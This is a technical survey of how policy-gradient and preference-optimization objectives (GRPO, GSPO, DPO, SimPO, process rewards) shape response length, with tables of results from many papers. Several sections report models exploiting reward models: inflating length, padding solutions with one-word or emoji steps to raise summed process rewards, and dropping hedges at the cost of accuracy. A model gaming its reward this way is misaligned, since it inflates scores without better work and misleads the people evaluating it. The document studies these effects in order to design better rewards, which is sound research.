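Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images and text, and changed only the loss function between runs. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. The two methods weight tokens identically in the first update on each batch, so the difference must arise in later updates, when the probability ratios have moved away from 1.

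Their explanation is that GSPO applies PPO's cap on the ratio to whole responses, whereas GRPO applies it to each token separately. In GSPO, a response that passes the cap therefore drops out of the update with all its tokens. The caps in this experiment were also unequal, as is common. A wrong response dropped out when its ratio fell below 0.998, and a correct one when its ratio rose above 1.0025. Wrong responses dropped out more often, so correct responses dominated the update. Dividing by length favors short responses among the correct ones, so the model's responses kept getting shorter.

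The ratio is an average per token, so these limits are looser than they look. An 800-token wrong response drops out only after its total probability has fallen by about 80%.

LUSPO keeps GSPO's ratio and caps and changes only the token weights. It did not produce the same collapse in length, which supports the claim that dividing by length is part of the cause. Running GSPO with equal caps on both sides would test whether the imbalance between correct and wrong responses is also necessary for the collapse.

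Response length also depended on the training data. GSPO shortened responses on ViRL39K, a collection of questions about science, charts and diagrams, but responses grew longer under the same method after a set of harder mathematics problems was added. The data can therefore outweigh the update's bias.

LUSPO's responses were much longer than GSPO's, and its scores were higher:

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
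|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Liu, Yin and colleagues treat faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability. Their results with images support this less clearly. Average scores on six benchmarks were 44.0% for GRPO, 43.6% for GSPO and 45.6% for LUSPO. GSPO scored only 0.4 points below GRPO even though its response length collapsed, which suggests that much of the text in GRPO's longer responses was unnecessary for these tasks.

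Reusing a batch for many updates can also shorten responses without GSPO. In preliminary runs, Nohara and colleagues collected responses to 512 prompts at a time and updated the model on 32 of them at a time. Responses became shorter and test scores fell. When they collected responses to 64 prompts and used all of them in one update, responses grew longer throughout training and scores remained stable. The collection and update batch sizes both changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse. It is still a reason to check how many updates each batch receives before attributing a trend in length to the averaging rule.

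### Weight per token and weight per response

Some critics say sequence averaging gives long responses too little weight, and others say token averaging gives them too much. Both descriptions are accurate, because one compares individual tokens and the other compares whole responses. Liu and colleagues compare tokens. Under GRPO, which uses sequence averaging, a token in an 800-token response has a quarter of the weight of a token in a 200-token response. But the two responses have the same total weight under GRPO, whereas token averaging gives the longer one four times as much.

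Giving long responses more weight doesn't necessarily make a model more verbose, because it strengthens both the reinforcement of long correct responses and the penalty on long wrong ones. In the running example, correct and wrong responses have the same lengths, so these effects balance under token averaging.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, examine what happens when the lengths differ. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. Let $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ be the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and let $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ be the average contributions of their tokens before multiplying by the advantage. With 0/1 rewards, the objective under token averaging is proportional to

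$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

If the longer wrong response in the running example had 2,800 tokens instead of 800, the wrong responses would total 3,000 tokens and the correct ones 1,000, so the wrong responses would make up three quarters of the total weight. Sequence averaging would split the weight equally between correct and wrong responses, but still favor short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

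Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages over all tokens in the correct responses and, separately, over all tokens in the wrong ones. It then weights each average by the number of responses in its set. In the modified example, each set gets half the total weight, and all tokens within a set count equally.

This method can still reproduce the bias of sequence averaging on hard problems. If only one of 16 responses is correct, the average over tokens in correct responses divides by that response's length. A short correct response then gets more weight per token than a long one would, as in GRPO.

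Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained for 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks, first at its peak during training and then at the last step.

| Model and training set | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
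|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Token averaging had the largest drop between its best and last scores in all four settings. Most other differences were about a point, too small to establish a ranking.

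The researchers conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses vary greatly in length, and that sequence averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, which has a larger gap between correct and wrong responses. Their scores only partly support this, since sequence averaging had the higher score at the last step for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k, and token averaging had the higher peak score for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. Nohara and colleagues found instability with sequence averaging, which is separate evidence that large variation in length favors token averaging.

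The imbalance between correct and wrong responses is also less harmful on average than it looks. For a single prompt, the expected contributions of correct and wrong responses to the policy gradient point in the same direction, because making wrong answers less likely is the same as making correct ones more likely. Tripling the weight of the wrong responses therefore makes the expected update larger without changing its direction. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, proves a general version of this for 0/1 rewards. If all correct responses have one weight and all wrong responses have another, a small enough step along the expected update always raises the success rate. Such a step can lower the success rate only if weights vary among the correct responses or among the wrong ones, as they do under sequence averaging.

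*Balanced Aggregation* reports that the training loss stayed well above zero under token averaging and close to zero under the other two rules. This difference does not show that the update under token averaging points the wrong way. At the first update on a batch, the loss under token averaging is $-\sum_i A_i T_i / N$, which is positive whenever wrong responses are longer than correct ones, so the higher loss reflects the difference in length.

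A more practical objection to giving every token the same weight is that it can make the gradient noisy. The gradient of an 800-token response is a sum of 800 terms, and if these vary independently, its variance is four times that of a 200-token response. A few long responses can then dominate an update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting a noisier gradient in exchange for less bias. *$\Delta L$ Normalization*, by He, Luo and colleagues, similarly argues that the rules of GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO all leave either bias or high variance.

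### Can an update be both unbiased and neutral about length?

Ding and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (2026) that no method can be both unbiased and length-invariant when the only reward comes at the end. Schwab notes that their analysis relies on explicit assumptions about which policies the model can realize.

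Token weights can make length neutrality conflict with unbiasedness. An update is length-neutral here if every response has the same total weight, $w_i T_i$. Consider two correct responses of 200 and 800 tokens. The true gradient weights their log-probabilities equally because they have the same reward. If the model can shift probability freely between them, an unbiased update must therefore use the same token weight $w_i$ for both. Their total weights are then $200w_i$ and $800w_i$, so the update isn't length-neutral. Setting $w_i = 1/T_i$ makes the total weights equal, but it biases the update because the token weights now differ.

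All five rules in the table fit this result. GRPO and GSPO give equal totals and unequal token weights, while Dr. GRPO, DAPO and LUSPO give unequal totals and equal token weights. The conflict disappears if all responses in a group have the same length, since every rule then gives every token the same weight. An earlier paper, *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), proposes training on pairs of equal length instead of correcting the loss. But comparing responses of equal length cannot teach the model whether a longer one would have been more likely to succeed.

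The theorem rules out a perfect rule but says little about how much harm an imperfect one does. A biased update can still improve the model, and Schwab works out when it does. In one example, a model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Length | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 steps | 10% |
| Correct | 1 step | 10% |
| Correct | 100 steps | 80% |

With sequence averaging, each token in the one-step response has 100 times the weight of a token in the other responses. The expected update makes the one-step response more likely, mostly by lowering the probability of the long correct response. That probability falls so far that the wrong response also becomes more likely, and the success rate drops below 90%.

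For these probabilities, the success rate falls only if the long responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. In the running example, where the ratio is four, the update would still raise the success rate. The result also depends on how the model's parameters control its probabilities, so the threshold of 33 does not apply to language models. In a separate simulation by Schwab, training with division by length lowered the average reward at first, but the reward later recovered and exceeded that of training without the division.

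### Fatemi's objection and the end token

Fatemi and colleagues reject the usual account of GRPO's length bias. They point out that a longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum, so the divisor alone does not determine the effect.

The objection is correct about the loss and the total weight of a response, but it does not remove the bias derived above. Before the first update, every token of a response contributes the same advantage, so the average equals that advantage at any length. The total weight is also 1 for both lengths in the table. However, the true gradient requires a total weight proportional to length, and the other tokens in the sum add no weight to a single decision, such as whether to stop at token 200.

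Their alternative argument concerns the token that ends a response. Their Theorem 2 states that the loss falls when this token becomes less likely if the advantage is negative, and when it becomes more likely if the advantage is positive. They conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses.

The theorem is true, but the same holds for every other token in the response. A wrong response of 800 tokens contains one decision to stop and 799 decisions to continue, and a negative advantage makes all of them less likely. Whether responses become longer depends on which effect is stronger. In the example of an answer that will be wrong either way, equal token weights make the two effects cancel exactly.

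Theorem 3 compares two correct responses with the same advantage, a short one of length $T_S$ and a long one of length $T_L$. It looks at the first token of each, which sets the model on one path or the other. The short response's first token gets the larger update if

$$\rho_S f_S > \frac{T_S}{T_L}\,\tilde\kappa\,\rho_L f_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability ratio of each first token, and $f$ is the size of the gradient at the model's output, which is larger for less likely tokens. The positive factor $\tilde\kappa$ depends on the network. If the lengths are 200 and 800 and the two first tokens are equally likely, the condition holds whenever $\tilde\kappa$ is below 4.

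The factor $T_S/T_L$ comes from GRPO's division by length. With a fixed divisor, it would be 1, and the theorem would not imply a preference for the shorter response. For correct responses, the alternative argument therefore leads to the same bias that Liu and colleagues described.

Fatemi and colleagues also show that GRPO treats unsolvable problems differently from PPO. In GRPO, the advantages are all zero when every response to a prompt is wrong, so they cannot encourage longer responses. But in a run on four unsolvable olympiad problems, the model began to write responses of fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, which they expect to be lower for short responses. That explanation is incomplete if the reference is the starting model, because the penalty then has no gradient until something else has changed the model.

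### The growth that remains

Without the division by length, training can still make responses longer if longer ones are more often correct. *Cliff* measures the net pressure on length in a group as $\sum_i A_i T_i$, where $A_i$ is a response's advantage and $T_i$ is its number of tokens. The advantages sum to zero, so the result is positive if correct responses are longer on average than wrong ones and negative if they are shorter.

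In the running example, correct and incorrect responses both average 500 tokens, so the pressure is zero. If the longer correct response had 1,200 tokens instead of 800, the sum would be +400. This calculation weights every token equally. With GRPO's division by length, the lengths would cancel and the sum would always be zero, so it can't be used to detect the bias of sequence averaging.

An unbiased update thus amplifies whatever relationship between length and correctness exists in the model's responses. This is useful when long responses succeed because of their extra reasoning. But it can also reinforce length that merely accompanies success, for example if a model happens to write more when it uses a reliable method. Training gradually removes such padding only if some shorter responses are equally correct and the reward favors brevity, which a 0/1 verifier's reward does not.

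Nohara and colleagues show how far responses can grow under token averaging. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of 16,000 tokens, both without a length penalty and with penalties of various strengths. On AIME 2024, the model without a penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5% of problems, while the best version with a penalty used about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7%. On the harder AIME 2025, however, accuracy rose with length across almost the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

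They also sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. In long responses, the most common answer was right more often, but individual responses also differed from it more often. On some tests the second effect was larger, so longer reasoning made a single response less reliable even though it improved the majority answer.

The verifier scores each response separately, so an unbiased update should not favor responses longer than the length at which single-response accuracy peaks on the training problems. That length may be greater for the training problems than for AIME 2024. If it is not, some of the growth in length under token averaging has a cause other than the weights on tokens.

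## Verbosity in models trained on human preferences

A verifier gives short and long correct answers the same score, but a reward model may not. Developers train reward models on pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked the one they prefer. If the preferred responses tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to score longer responses higher even when the extra text adds nothing. The verbosity of chat models could come from this bias, the definition of the return, or the update rule.

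### From the score to the return

A reward model usually scores the whole response once, so with γ = 1 any preference for length carries over fully into the return. If a reward model gives a correct 200-token response a score of 1.0 and an equally good 800-token response 1.3, the returns are also 1.0 and 1.3. At γ = 0.999, the returns from the first token would be 0.82 and 0.58, so the shorter response would have the higher return.

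The KL penalty partly counteracts the preference for longer responses, because it grows with length when drift is spread evenly over the tokens. But the policy that exactly maximizes the penalized reward still multiplies the likelihood of the longer response, relative to the shorter one, by $e^{0.3/\beta}$. This factor is about 20 at β = 0.1 and 400 at β = 0.05, so a slight bias in the scores can produce a large change in length.

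### *A Long Way to Go*

Researchers had long noticed that responses grew during preference training, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues looked for the cause by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues with pairs of responses written by a language model, one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

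"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorts responses into 20-token length bins and compares rewards before and after PPO within each bin to measure how much of the reward gain came from length. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer responses. The 2% figure is less reliable because few WebGPT responses had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the shares were 15%, 19% and 57%. Stack may have the highest share because its responses were already close to the length limit.

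Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length, $1 - |T/L - 1|$, which is highest when the response has a target length of $L$ tokens. A panel of simulated judges preferred the resulting models to the starting models about as often as it preferred models trained with a real reward model:

| Dataset | Reward model | Length only | Length only, no KL penalty | Longest of 8 from starting model |
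|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 53% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 58% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 51% | 52% |

On Stack, picking the longest of eight responses did almost as well as length-only training, so the judges' bias towards length could explain nearly all of the gain. That bias could not explain the gain on the other two datasets, where the longest-of-eight responses were longer than those from length-only training but won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text.

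They also tried three separate changes to PPO to stop the growth: raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, leaving responses above a length threshold out of the update, and subtracting a penalty proportional to length. The table gives average lengths in tokens. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Dataset | Before training | Standard PPO | Strong KL penalty | Long responses left out | Length penalty |
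|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 127 | Failed |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | Failed | Failed |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | Failed | 72 |

Most of the successful runs reduced the growth in response length, but responses were still longer than before training in every one of them, and rewards were lower than under standard PPO. The judges also preferred standard PPO in most cases. One would expect this if the reward model gave longer responses higher scores and had learned little else that PPO could exploit.

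Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the preference data until longer and shorter responses won equally often, then trained a new reward model. On Stack, the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO with this reward model produced responses of 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. The return and the training method were the same, so the growth in length on Stack under standard PPO must have come from the reward model.

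Balancing did not work on every dataset. On WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance at picking the winner, and on RLCD the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Correlations this strong are surprising because longer responses won only 56% to 63% of the original pairs. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the pairs they separated with confidence were mainly those where the longer response won. The reward models may therefore learn to prefer longer responses from a small set of easy pairs and apply that preference everywhere.

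In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) also isolated the effect of the reward model, training a 32-billion-parameter model for company use with GRPO and two reward models. When they added the company's preference data to the reward model's training, responses on an internal test averaged 362 tokens instead of 286 and scored slightly lower. On a public test in Russian, the two versions had the same average length. The update rule can still contribute to verbosity, since some public PPO code divides the loss by response length, but that isn't needed to explain the results of either comparison.

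### Length bias in newer reward models

Length bias persists in current models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward model doubled its average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A high score therefore didn't require most of the extra text produced under plain GRPO.

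However, not every reward model favors long responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem, it compared a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, a concise version of about 170 words and a verbose version of about 480. An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer ones picked it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A language model trained on such scores could become too terse, and the definition of return would again not be the cause.

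Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in a reward model's activations that separates verbose from concise answers, and removing it. This narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

A length correction can look successful and still leave a bias that affects training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined a published method that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. Across all prompts, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, the four newest reward models favored short responses after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. GRPO and RLOO compare responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters for them.

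Penalizing length directly can also create other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward model's score. The strongest penalty reduced responses from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Hedging adds words and tends to lower reward model scores, so cutting it may have been an easy way to save tokens. None of the 30 published bias corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a side effect like this.

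*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes redundancy and excessive caution as ways to exploit a reward model. Instead of penalizing length, its method limits how far a measure of activity in the model's final layer moves from its starting value. In comparisons using Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred this method's responses 46% to 69% of the time, depending on the test, and those of PPO with a length penalty 9% to 22% of the time.

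Length penalties can work well in combination with other changes. When Tsymboi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the reward model alone, it learned to pose extra questions to itself and answer them. They then reduced the reward based on the response's length relative to a larger model's answer to the same prompt. Multiplying a negative score by a factor below 1 would have raised it and so encouraged length, as discounting does, so their formula makes negative scores more negative. With this penalty, responses on the Russian test averaged 1,274 tokens, fewer than the 1,388 before reinforcement learning. Also raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the average to 1,220 and increased the win rate from 82.7% to 86.0%.

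### The summed score in DPO

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of winning and losing responses, usually without sampling new ones. It relies on the formula for the policy that exactly maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives each response $y$ an implied score:

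$$\hat R(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The full formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses are compared. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat R(y_w) - \hat R(y_l))$, where the logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that $y_w$ wins.

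Because the score is a sum, many slightly favored tokens can outweigh a few strongly favored ones. The table shows two responses at β = 0.1.

| Response | Change from the reference model | Sum of log-ratios | Score | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 20 tokens twice as likely, the rest unchanged | 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.069 |
| 800 tokens | Every token 2% more likely | 15.8 | 1.58 | 0.020 |

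The longer response has the higher score even though none of its tokens changed by more than 2%.

A model can produce many small increases like these by stopping less often. Suppose the reference model has a 0.2% chance of ending its response at each token, and training halves this to 0.1%. Every token that continues the response becomes about 0.1% more likely, while the end token becomes half as likely. At β = 0.1, the score of an 800-token response rises by 0.01 and that of a 200-token response falls by 0.05. The model now fits every pair with a longer winner slightly better without learning anything about quality, and its average response has grown from 500 tokens to 1,000. Pairs with shorter winners have the opposite effect, so if winners are longer on average, the net effect at the start of training is to lengthen responses.

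Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a small difference in length between preferred and rejected responses can greatly increase the length of a trained model's responses. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet DPO-trained models with 2.8 billion parameters wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

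The size of β helps explain this. If the longer of two otherwise similar responses wins 60% of the time, DPO fits the data by making their scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the longer response's probability to the shorter one's must then be 58 times what it was under the reference model. At β = 0.5, the factor is only 2.25. Park and colleagues did find that responses got longer as β got smaller. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that fits the same data amplifies the preference in the same way, because it has the same optimum. The amplification also applies to features that people value for good reason.

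Park and colleagues attribute the growth in length to responses unlike those in the training data. DPO's implied score had little or no correlation with length on the original pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on the trained models' own responses. Part of that correlation follows from the definition of the score, which is based on the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's. Averaged over the trained model's own responses, this log-ratio is the model's KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative, so each extra token tends to add to the score. Some correlation would appear even after training on data with no length bias, so the correlation is weak evidence about what caused the growth.

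### Adjusting the sum

Park and colleagues corrected for length by starting from an objective that charges α for every token. Carrying this through the DPO derivation changes the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat R(y_w) - \hat R(y_l) + \alpha(T_w - T_l)\big)$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the winner and loser. If the winner is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of its win, so the model has less to learn from the pair. If the winner is shorter, the model has more to learn.

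In experiments, length-regularized DPO kept responses much closer to their original length. Standard DPO also limits length when β is high, but regularized runs at lower β produced responses of similar length with win rates up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. At the same β, the regularized models produced much shorter responses than standard DPO, and their win rates were not significantly different. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and tends to prefer long answers, which put the regularized models at a disadvantage.

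Other researchers changed how much each token counts. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of the part of the longer response that exceeds the shorter one's length, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) gives later tokens less weight, much as a discount factor would. It compares 1,000 pairs, finds a larger DPO loss when the preferred response is the longer one, and argues that this makes training concentrate on those pairs.

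### SimPO and the per-token average

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average and dropped the reference model:

$$\hat R_{\text{SimPO}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

SimPO also requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a fixed margin. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens matters more in SimPO than in DPO, because log-probabilities are negative and a longer response nearly always has a lower sum. If SimPO used the sum, the model would have to raise the probabilities in a long winner a great deal just to match a short loser's score. DPO's reference model cancels much of this difference, since a long response has a low total probability under both the reference model and the model being trained.

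The average log-probability rewards text whose tokens are predictable, regardless of length. Suppose a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −0.5. Adding 100 tokens of stock phrases averaging −0.1 lowers the sum from −100 to −110 but raises the average to −0.37. A model that wrote its own responses to maximize this average would therefore benefit from formulaic filler. SimPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, so the model can't add filler to them. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a reference model, it could in principle reach a low loss and still write badly.

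As in GRPO, averaging also gives each token of a long response a weaker push in the update, whether the response won or lost.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after a statistical correction for length.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length-regularized DPO | SimPO | SimPO with a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
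| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | – |

Replacing the average token log probability in SimPO's reward with the sum removed most of the method's gain, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. This is the clearest evidence for averaging, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The comparison with DPO is less informative about length. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO shortened responses by 3% and SimPO by 4%. A SimPO version of Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote responses 17% longer than the original model's. SimPO's advantage over DPO must therefore come mainly from something other than brevity.

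### Mixed results in recent work

Recent studies report conflicting results on whether DPO lengthens responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares methods on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, starting from two models, one trained only to imitate good answers and the other a finished instruction-following model.

| Method | Win rate, imitation only | Tokens | Win rate, instruct | Tokens |
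|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.9% | 1,254 | 37.6% | 580 |
| DPO | 38.5% | 921 | 54.0% | 533 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 28.7% | 731 | 55.0% | 524 |
| SimPO | 47.0% | 796 | 54.9% | 505 |

DPO shortened responses in both cases. With the first starting point, length regularization shortened them further but lowered the win rate by almost 10 points, which suggests that it removed useful text. With the second, the three methods were nearly equal.

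For other methods in the same comparison, length depended on more than whether the method summed or averaged log-probabilities. CPO, which sums them with no reference model, gave the longest responses from both starting points, which fits the argument for averaging. But SLiC-HF also sums them with no reference model, and its responses averaged only 556 tokens from the first starting point. RRHF averages them, and its responses grew to 1,506 tokens. All three methods also train the model to imitate winning responses, so the length of those responses may matter as much as the scoring formula.

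In other studies, DPO still makes responses much longer. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), it lengthened the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 25%, from 6,273 to 7,839 tokens. Tsymboi and colleagues found that responses on their Russian test grew by 49%, from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens, and that selecting more pairs in which the preferred response was shorter only reduced the length to 2,010. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested DPO in repeated rounds, with the model generating new responses in each, and found that neither a length penalty nor length regularization shortened responses much.

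Differences in the preference data could explain why DPO lengthens responses in some studies and shortens them in others. The weak effect of rebalancing suggests that token counts are only part of the relevant difference. Winning responses may also contain more examples, caveats and headings, and a model that learns to add these will write more even if winners and losers in its training data are equally long. Even so, the Allen Institute for AI adjusted the preference data for its open model Olmo 3 to favor brevity before training with DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that common ways of building such data often promote overly verbose responses.

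## Rewards for each reasoning step, and step inflation

Process rewards score each reasoning step, so unlike an outcome reward, they indicate which part of a wrong solution was at fault. The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a network trained to judge whether a step is correct. People provide some of the training labels. A program generates others by completing the solution several times from a given step and labeling the step correct if any completion reaches the right answer.

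Developers must then combine the step scores into a return. The model divides its own output into steps, so it can change the number of steps without changing the work. The table compares four solutions to the same problem, where each correct step scores 1 and each wrong step scores 0.

| Solution | Sum | Fraction correct | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all correct | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 steps, all correct | 20 | 1 | 1 |
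| 5 steps, one wrong | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20 steps, one wrong | 19 | 0.95 | 0 |

Each extra correct step raises the sum of the step rewards, so a 20-step solution with a mistake scores higher than a flawless 5-step one. Splitting a flawless solution into more steps does not change the fraction of steps that are correct. But if there is a mistake, splitting the correct work around it raises the fraction, for example from 4 of 5 steps (0.8) to 19 of 20 (0.95). The sum and the fraction therefore both encourage step inflation, in which a model divides its work into more steps than it needs. Additional good steps do not raise the minimum step reward.

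### What a sum pays for

Summing step scores encourages extra steps only if their scores are positive. Many process reward models (PRMs) output the probability that a step is correct, which is never negative, so even a step that is probably wrong adds to the return.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. They added a process reward model's scores, summed over steps, to a success reward for the right answer. Solutions became much longer, with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and later wrote steps containing a single word or an emoji. The return for this solution was 146, although no step can score above 1. Some late filler steps scored only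 0.1 to 0.2, but even those increased the return.

The PRM's training labels help explain the high scores. A step was labeled correct if any of several completions from that point succeeded. An empty remark after sound work leaves the problem just as solvable, so it also counts as correct. The success reward was too small to prevent the padding. In Gao and colleagues' standard settings, a right answer earned 5, while six filler steps at 0.95 each earned 5.7.

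One possible remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for each step, but any step that scores above the penalty still raises the return. To make filler steps that score 0.95 lower the return, the penalty would have to exceed 0.95, and then nearly every useful step would lower it too. Another remedy is to average the scores, but a model can raise the average by adding steps that score above it. Gao and colleagues tested both on artificial solutions. When they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, both methods gave the padded version a higher return than the original.

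The paper's first remedy, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.2 gets -0.5. No step can then raise the return, and each further step might lower it, so the model has a mild incentive to write fewer steps. The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model picks its most likely token each time and when it samples.

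| Training reward | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success reward only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus summed process rewards | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The figures for summed process rewards come from the first of five passes through the data, because the model deteriorated further after that. For this model, the more careful returns used in the two remedies clearly stopped the process rewards from doing harm, but their gain over the success reward alone was about one point.

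*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes a similar decline, in which the reward from two ordinary kinds of PRM rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. The paper's method, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, avoided the decline.

### Replacing the sum with a minimum

When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its worst step, since one error can ruin an argument. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the same rule in training. In its method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one has a return equal to the lowest score in the solution, and later steps have a return of zero.

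To avoid rewriting the training code, they transform the scores and then add them up as usual. For step $i$ with score $r_i$, the new reward is

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

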